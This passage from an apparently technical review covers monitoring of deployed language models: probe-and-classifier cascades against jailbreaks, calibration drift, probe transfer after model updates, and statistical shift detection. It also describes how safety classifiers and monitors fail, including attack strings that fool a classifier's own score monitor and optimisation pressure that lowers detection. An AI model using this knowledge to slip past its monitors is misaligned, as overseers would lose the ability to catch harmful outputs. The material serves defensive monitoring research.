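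Cunningham and colleagues' cascade does examine outputs, together with the conversation that led to them, and follows the high-score rule. A linear probe reads every exchange as Claude writes its reply. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too. The final score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe therefore still affects the result after it triggers the escalation. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. Overhead is relative to the oldest system. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

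| System | Relative overhead | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

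The formula for mean compute explains most of the last step. In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one used a third as much compute as the larger one, which examined about 10% of traffic. Mean compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the larger classifier, and the small one accounted for 77% of it. With a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the mean drops to about 0.055, an eightfold reduction that matches the reported one. When the first stage examines all traffic and uses most of the compute, a cascade can save little more unless that stage becomes lighter.

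The cascade contributed less to the earlier drop from 150% to 27.8%, because a newer, more efficient large classifier would have cut the computation to a third without any first stage. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation of classifiers.

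The improvement in security is less certain than the saving. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The refusal rate has no conformal guarantee and was measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the system ran in the background without blocking anything.

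### More than two stages

An operator could use three stages, for example a probe, then a small classifier, then a large judge. Bouchard tested whether longer cascades improve the accuracy of answers, using eight language models, five benchmarks and nine escalation scores. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three, four or five models gave no further improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points on average.

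Part of the reason is that a longer cascade has more thresholds to fit, so it can look better on the data used to choose them than on new data. The escalation scores matter too. Bouchard simulated scores with an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model added 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. When they also reflected how hard the question was for the other models, that gain disappeared at the same AUROC.

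## Keeping alarms valid when traffic or the model changes

Calibration compares new outputs with outputs that were normal when the operator collected them. Suppose the shop's AI assistant writes 100-token answers, and the alarm sounds when an answer's least likely token has a probability below a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Customers then start asking several questions in one prompt, and the answers grow to 300 tokens. If the tokens are independent, a normal answer now avoids the alarm with probability 0.95³, so the false-alarm rate rises to 14.3%.

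A new topic can also raise the false alarm rate. Suppose the shop starts selling garden machinery, and normal answers about it raise alarms 20% of the time because they contain unusual part names. When these answers make up 30% of traffic, the overall rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%. If answers instead shrank to 50 tokens, the rate would fall to about 2.5%, and the threshold would be stricter than necessary and miss some anomalies.

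### Three causes of drift

The most familiar reason alarms stop being valid is new traffic: the model stays the same, but people ask it different things. This probably explains why Gao's thresholds, set for a 10% false alarm rate, gave almost 20% on new agent tasks. It is also why Gemini probes trained on short prompts missed most attacks hidden in long ones.

A new model version can change the scores even on the same prompts, because it assigns different probabilities and has different activations. The old calibration scores then come from a model that is no longer in use. An operator who knows about the update in advance can recalibrate before launch by running the new version on stored prompts.

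The third cause is pressure to pass the monitor. Developers may use the monitor's score to train or select a model, or users may reword requests until one gets through. Both make low-scoring outputs more common, including bad ones. The detection rate can then fall while the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, so an operator who tracks only false alarms won't notice. Recalibrating on normal outputs won't help, because the score has become worse at separating good outputs from bad.

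### Which scores survive a new model

Probes are the most closely tied to one version of a model because each learned weight applies to a particular activation. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory, and others fine-tuned it on new data. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 1–3% of the tests after quantisation and in 43–54% after fine-tuning.

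Across all the updates, probes for high-stakes requests lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC but 11.7 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-alarm rate. These figures leave out any further error from keeping the old threshold, because holding the false-alarm rate at 1% means resetting the threshold for each updated model.

The information that the probes relied on had mostly moved rather than disappeared. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it in a targeted test.

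Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, go further and move probes between unrelated models. They describe each text by how its activations u compare with the activations v of a fixed set of other texts, called anchors:

angle = arccos(u · v / (|u| × |v|))

With 300 anchors, every model turns a text into 300 angles, however many activations it has. The operator trains a probe on one model's angles, runs the anchors through the new model once, and reuses the probe without new labels. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the margin by which the original AUROC exceeded 0.5.

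Results varied widely around the average. When the probes predicted which of two answers was correct, transfer barely changed AUROC on MMLU exam questions (0.962 to 0.959) but reduced it from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The operator also has to recalibrate the alarm on the new model.

An outside verifier reads only text, so it can still run when the model that wrote the text changes, but it needs recalibration because the new model may write in a different style. Unfamiliar subject matter is a bigger problem. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a small safety classifier on several kinds of supposedly harmless traffic, and the classifier rated 62% of the creative-writing prompts as unsafe.

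Replacing the verifier can also cause failures. Leong asked three reasoning models to rate 100 prompts each, with a limit of 16 tokens per reply. Their hidden reasoning used all 16 tokens, and every reply came back empty. With 500 tokens, all three separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly. One of them, OpenAI's o3, needed 46 tokens to give a valid rating half the time on simple harmless prompts, but 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached. A limit that looks adequate on ordinary traffic may therefore be too low for attacks. If the software replaces empty replies with a default score, the operator may not notice the failure.

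### Comparing recent scores with old ones

Labels usually arrive late, if at all, so operators look for changes in the scores themselves. A sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the latest scores, for example the last 100, with a stored reference set:

D = largest value, over all x, of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

F(x) is the share of scores that are at most x. In the example with longer answers, if a share u of the old scores is at most x, only u³ of the new ones are. The gap is widest when u is 0.58 and u³ is 0.19, so D is about 0.385. The garden machinery may be much harder to detect. If it affects only the highest scores, D could be as low as 0.045 even though the false alarm rate has nearly doubled, from 5% to 9.5%.

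Random variation also produces gaps, and it has many chances to do so because a sliding window repeats the test. Leong therefore ran the test on 50 streams with no change, recorded the largest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of these values. In one later experiment, the alarm level was 0.292 with 100 reference scores and 0.187 with 500. The longer answers would exceed both levels, but the garden machinery might exceed neither. The test compares whole distributions, while false alarms depend only on the top few per cent of scores, so it makes sense to also track the share of outputs that raise an alarm.

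### How quickly the test noticed a change

Leong's main experiment tested this method on four safety classifiers that rate prompts. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation have 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma have 8 and 9 billion. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of a different kind. The experiment covered every combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random seeds, for a total of 800 runs.

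The test detected the change in 694 runs, or 86.8%. To count as a detection, the alarm had to come after the change, and a matching stream without a change had to stay quiet. All 800 streams raised an alarm eventually, so the other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed changes. The mean delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. It varied widely between classifiers:

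| Kind of change | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Mixed languages | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long wrapper | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Attack string | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Attack strings took longest to detect with DeBERTa, the classifier they were designed to fool, but were the easiest change to detect with Llama Guard. A single monitor setting is therefore unlikely to suit every classifier.

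These changes were far more abrupt than most drift in a live service. The prompts switched from harmless to mostly harmful, so the test detected a surge of harmful requests rather than a gradual loss of accuracy. The long-wrapper results are also misleading because the software cut each text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful part from two-thirds of the examples.

Weaker changes took much longer to detect. In a simulation with DeBERTa, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected 80% of cases only when at least 20% of the traffic changed, and detection then took about 365 prompts. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, could detect a 4% change after about 930 prompts. But its false-alarm rate on mixed harmless traffic was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not resolve the discrepancy.

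The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had trouble with mixed traffic too. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when harmless traffic included conversation, code and creative writing. Recalibrating on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Attacks designed to get past a classifier were the hardest to detect from that classifier's own scores. With 22 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa, a monitor of DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Checking for disagreement with a second classifier worked better. Of 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa rated as safe, this check caught 37 using Llama Guard and 46 using Text-Moderation. It is less effective if the attacker can also optimise against the second classifier.

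### Betting against uniform p-values

A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence with each output instead of comparing windows. If nothing has changed, conformal p-values with random tie-breaking are uniform, meaning they are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The martingale is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that small p-values will be more common than a uniform distribution would give. Each new p-value multiplies this wealth by a number that averages 1 if the p-values are uniform, so the gambler can't expect to profit unless something has changed.

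One such bet, available in the nonconform package from Hennhöfer and colleagues, multiplies wealth by 0.5/√p:

| p-value | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 12.5 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 62.5 |

As in *E-valuator*, the alarm sounds when wealth reaches 1/α, or 20 for α = 0.05. At that threshold, Ville's inequality keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the stream runs. The alarm means the stream has changed and doesn't identify any particular output as anomalous.

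A long run of normal outputs makes this gambler slow to react. When p-values are uniform, wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per output, so after 100 outputs it is around four billionths. If every p-value then dropped to 0.04, the gambler would need 25 outputs to reach 20, compared with four when starting fresh.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the starting wealth among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so that whenever the change comes, some gambler is about to start with a full share. The detection delay then grows only logarithmically with the length of the quiet period, and Liu and colleagues proved that no method with the same kind of false-alarm bound can avoid that growth. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations, their method detected changes two to five times as fast as earlier martingales.

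### Why a fixed calibration set makes the bets unfair

Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair given everything the gambler has seen so far. Independent, uniform p-values meet this condition, and ranking each new score among all earlier ones, including live ones, produces such p-values. P-values from one fixed calibration set do not meet it, because they depend on one another just as the p-values in a batch do. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derived the exact form of this dependence. If nothing has changed, then

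probability that live output t takes rank j = (1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where n is the number of calibration scores and N_j is how many earlier live outputs took rank j. With 199 calibration answers, the first live answer has a 1/200 chance, or 0.5%, of scoring above them all. If three of the first 100 live answers do so, the chance for the next one is 4/300, or 1.3%. Those three answers are evidence that the calibration set happened to contain too few high scores. A gambler who bets on small p-values can profit from that, and the false-alarm rate may exceed α even though nothing has changed. For this reason, Hennhöfer and colleagues describe their own examples with a fixed calibration set as illustrative only.

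Adding live outputs to the reference set restores independence, but after a change, the new kind of output also enters the set and soon looks normal, so the evidence of the change weakens.

The test can stay valid with a fixed calibration set in two ways. One, proposed by Shaer and colleagues and described by Liu and colleagues, charges the gambler a fee on every bet to cover uncertainty about the calibration set. A standard fee is √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) per unit staked. With n = 199 answers and δ = 0.05, the fee is 0.096, so the gambler can expect to profit only if the average p-value moves from 0.5 to below 0.404 or above 0.596. The chance of a false alarm is then at most α plus roughly δ.

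The other, from Kuang and Xia, uses the exact formula to set fair odds and needs no fee. It reached 80% detection sooner than the fee-based method in all the simulated settings taken from Shaer and colleagues' work. Kuang and Xia also proved that a fixed calibration set limits how reliably any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution of scores can detect a change, so watching the stream for longer cannot fully make up for a small calibration set.

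Leong tried a martingale with a fixed reference set, without either correction. Its false-alarm rate was at most 1% in tests, but Leong did not prove it valid or claim that it detects more changes than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. When 20% of Llama Guard's traffic changed gradually, the martingale detected the change in 13% of cases, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it in 97%.

### WATCH and the difference between mild and harmful changes

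A change in traffic is often harmless, but *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) showed that conformal test martingales do not generally distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. They can also miss a harmful change that happened before monitoring began, because all the observations they compare come from the same changed distribution.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) present a system that tries to adapt to mild changes and raise an alarm for more severe ones. Their running example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection.

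1. One martingale monitors only the inputs, such as patients' ages.
2. If it detects a change, WATCH gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones.
3. A second martingale bets on p-values computed with these weights. If the weights have corrected for the change, the p-values stay uniform and there is no alarm.
4. If the second martingale does raise an alarm, the first helps to identify the cause. If both have detected a change, the new patients probably differ too much for weighting to help, for example because they are much older than any in the calibration data. If only the second has, the link between inputs and outcomes has probably changed, for example because a new microbe is making children unusually ill.

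On medical spending data with a mild change, an ordinary martingale raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. On three datasets with harmful changes, WATCH took an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations to raise an alarm. A sequential test that tracked the model's error rate directly took 537, 603 and 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. An ordinary martingale was as fast as WATCH, so the weights reduce unnecessary alarms but don't speed up detection.

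WATCH is harder to use for a chatbot, because its main score compares each prediction with the true outcome, and operators rarely learn the right answer to every question. The experiments used tabular data and small images, not language models. The theory also needed a correction, because the first four versions of the paper left out the condition that each new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say that the experiments are unaffected. To save computation, WATCH also stops adding to its calibration set once it starts adapting, and Kuang and Xia's result suggests that the p-values may no longer be independent after that.

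### Recalibrating and reweighting

The most reliable fix is to build a new calibration set from current traffic and the current model's outputs. People must confirm enough of these outputs as normal, and until they do, the operator has no valid threshold.

Weighting makes use of the old data in the meantime. Each calibration output gets a weight w, the density ratio, which is how common its kind of input is now divided by how common it was at calibration. The p-value becomes

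p = (total weight of calibration scores at or above the new score + the new output's weight) / (total weight of all calibration scores + the new output's weight)

Suppose 160 of 200 calibration answers were to short questions and 40 to long ones, but 60% of live questions are now long. Short questions get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and long ones 0.6/0.2 = 3. Now suppose two of the short-question answers and six of the long-question ones score at least as high as a new answer to a long question. Without weights, p is 9/201, or 0.045, which triggers an alarm set at 5%. Weighting raises p to (1 + 18 + 3)/203, or 0.108, so the new answer isn't flagged.

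Weighting reduces the effective sample size. The usual estimate of that size is (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), which here is 40,000/400 = 100, so the 200 calibration answers provide about as much information as 100 unweighted ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues also require that what counts as normal for a given kind of input stays the same, and that the calibration data include every kind of input that now occurs. If the shop had never received a question about garden machinery, it would have no calibration answers on that topic to weight more heavily.

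The operator also has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and converting its predictions to ratios. Leong found that this failed for three of the four safety classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and the calibration set had only 300 examples, so a simple classifier could separate old from new perfectly. It scored every calibration example as completely unlike the new traffic, so they all got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they had no effect. The failure is easy to miss because equal weights give an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, which looks ideal.

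Leong reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. The target was for 90% of the classifier's prediction sets to contain the true label. Each set can hold "safe", "unsafe", both or neither. With 32 dimensions, the share of sets containing the true label after the switch to public jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. The weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and the weights for both models collapsed with 128.

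These gains are weaker evidence than they appear. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the prompts after the change were harmful, so the experiment tested whether harmful prompts kept "unsafe" as a possible label, not whether false alarms stayed under control. A set that contains both labels always counts as correct, and Leong did not measure how often sets contained both. For Llama Guard, the effective sample size also dropped to about 20, which is too small for a strict threshold.

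### Updating the threshold from feedback

If reviewers check outputs as they come in, the operator can adjust α continuously. This is adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. For false alarms, after each normal output, the update is

new working α = old working α + γ × (target α − e)

where e is 1 if the output raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the speed. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, a false alarm lowers the working α by 0.0095 and each quiet normal output raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one normal output in 20 raises an alarm. No assumption about exchangeability is necessary, but the rate is controlled only over the long run, and it can be well off target for a while after a sudden change.

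The feedback has to distinguish false alarms from real ones. Otherwise the rule would count a surge of real anomalies as false alarms and make the alarm less sensitive while anomalies were most frequent. If anomalies are rare, reviewing only the alarms may be enough, since nearly all the other outputs are normal. Finding missed anomalies still requires checking a random sample of the outputs that passed, as in Kiyani and colleagues' cascade.

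Kotte tested adaptive updating on a related problem, which is to limit the average error among the answers a service releases by withholding the least reliable ones. There is a limit to what any threshold can do here. If μ is the average error before withholding, α is the target and M is the largest possible error on one answer, then

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α)

Suppose 24 of 100 answers are wrong and the target is 10% wrong among those released. Even with a perfect score, the system would have to withhold 15.6% of answers, all of them wrong, leaving 8.4 wrong answers among 84.4. If new traffic raises the error rate to 50%, the minimum share withheld rises to 44%, and recalibration can't lower it.

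Real scores do worse than this minimum, and limited data adds a further margin. Kotte tried to guarantee error targets of 20% or less with 90% confidence, in 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. Hoeffding's inequality adds √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error on n released answers. With 500 answers and δ = 0.1, this is 5.5 percentage points, so a 10% target requires an observed error of at most 4.5%. Hoeffding's bound gave a guarantee in 51 combinations, Bernstein's inequality, which is tighter when errors vary little, in 72, and a method based on betting in 80. None of these guarantees failed on the test data. At a looser target of 30%, Hoeffding's simpler bound gave guarantees in 42 of 179 combinations, compared with 41 for betting and 35 for Bernstein.

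The tests under changing conditions had mixed results:

| Change | Fixed threshold: target missed | Adaptive threshold: target missed |
|---|---|---|
| Later part of the same dataset | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Growing share of difficult examples | 8%, rising to 56% | Under 12% |
| Switch to a different dataset | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

After a switch to a different dataset, the models were wrong 40–84% of the time, while the target was 10%. Meeting that target would have required withholding at least a third of the answers, and the few runs that met it withheld almost all of them.

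The adaptive results are in some doubt because the update rule, as Kotte prints it, works backwards. It lowers the score needed for release when errors are too frequent and raises it when they are rare. This may be a misprint, but if the code uses the same rule, the experiments are not a fair test of adaptive updating.

A different method met the target in all 16 dataset switches. It used the correct label for every answer, including withheld ones, and released answers only when it had enough evidence that the error was under control. On streams where the target was achievable, it released 65–97% of answers. Kotte also proved that if a service gets feedback only on the answers it releases and conditions can change in any way, no method can guarantee the error limit at all times unless it releases nothing.
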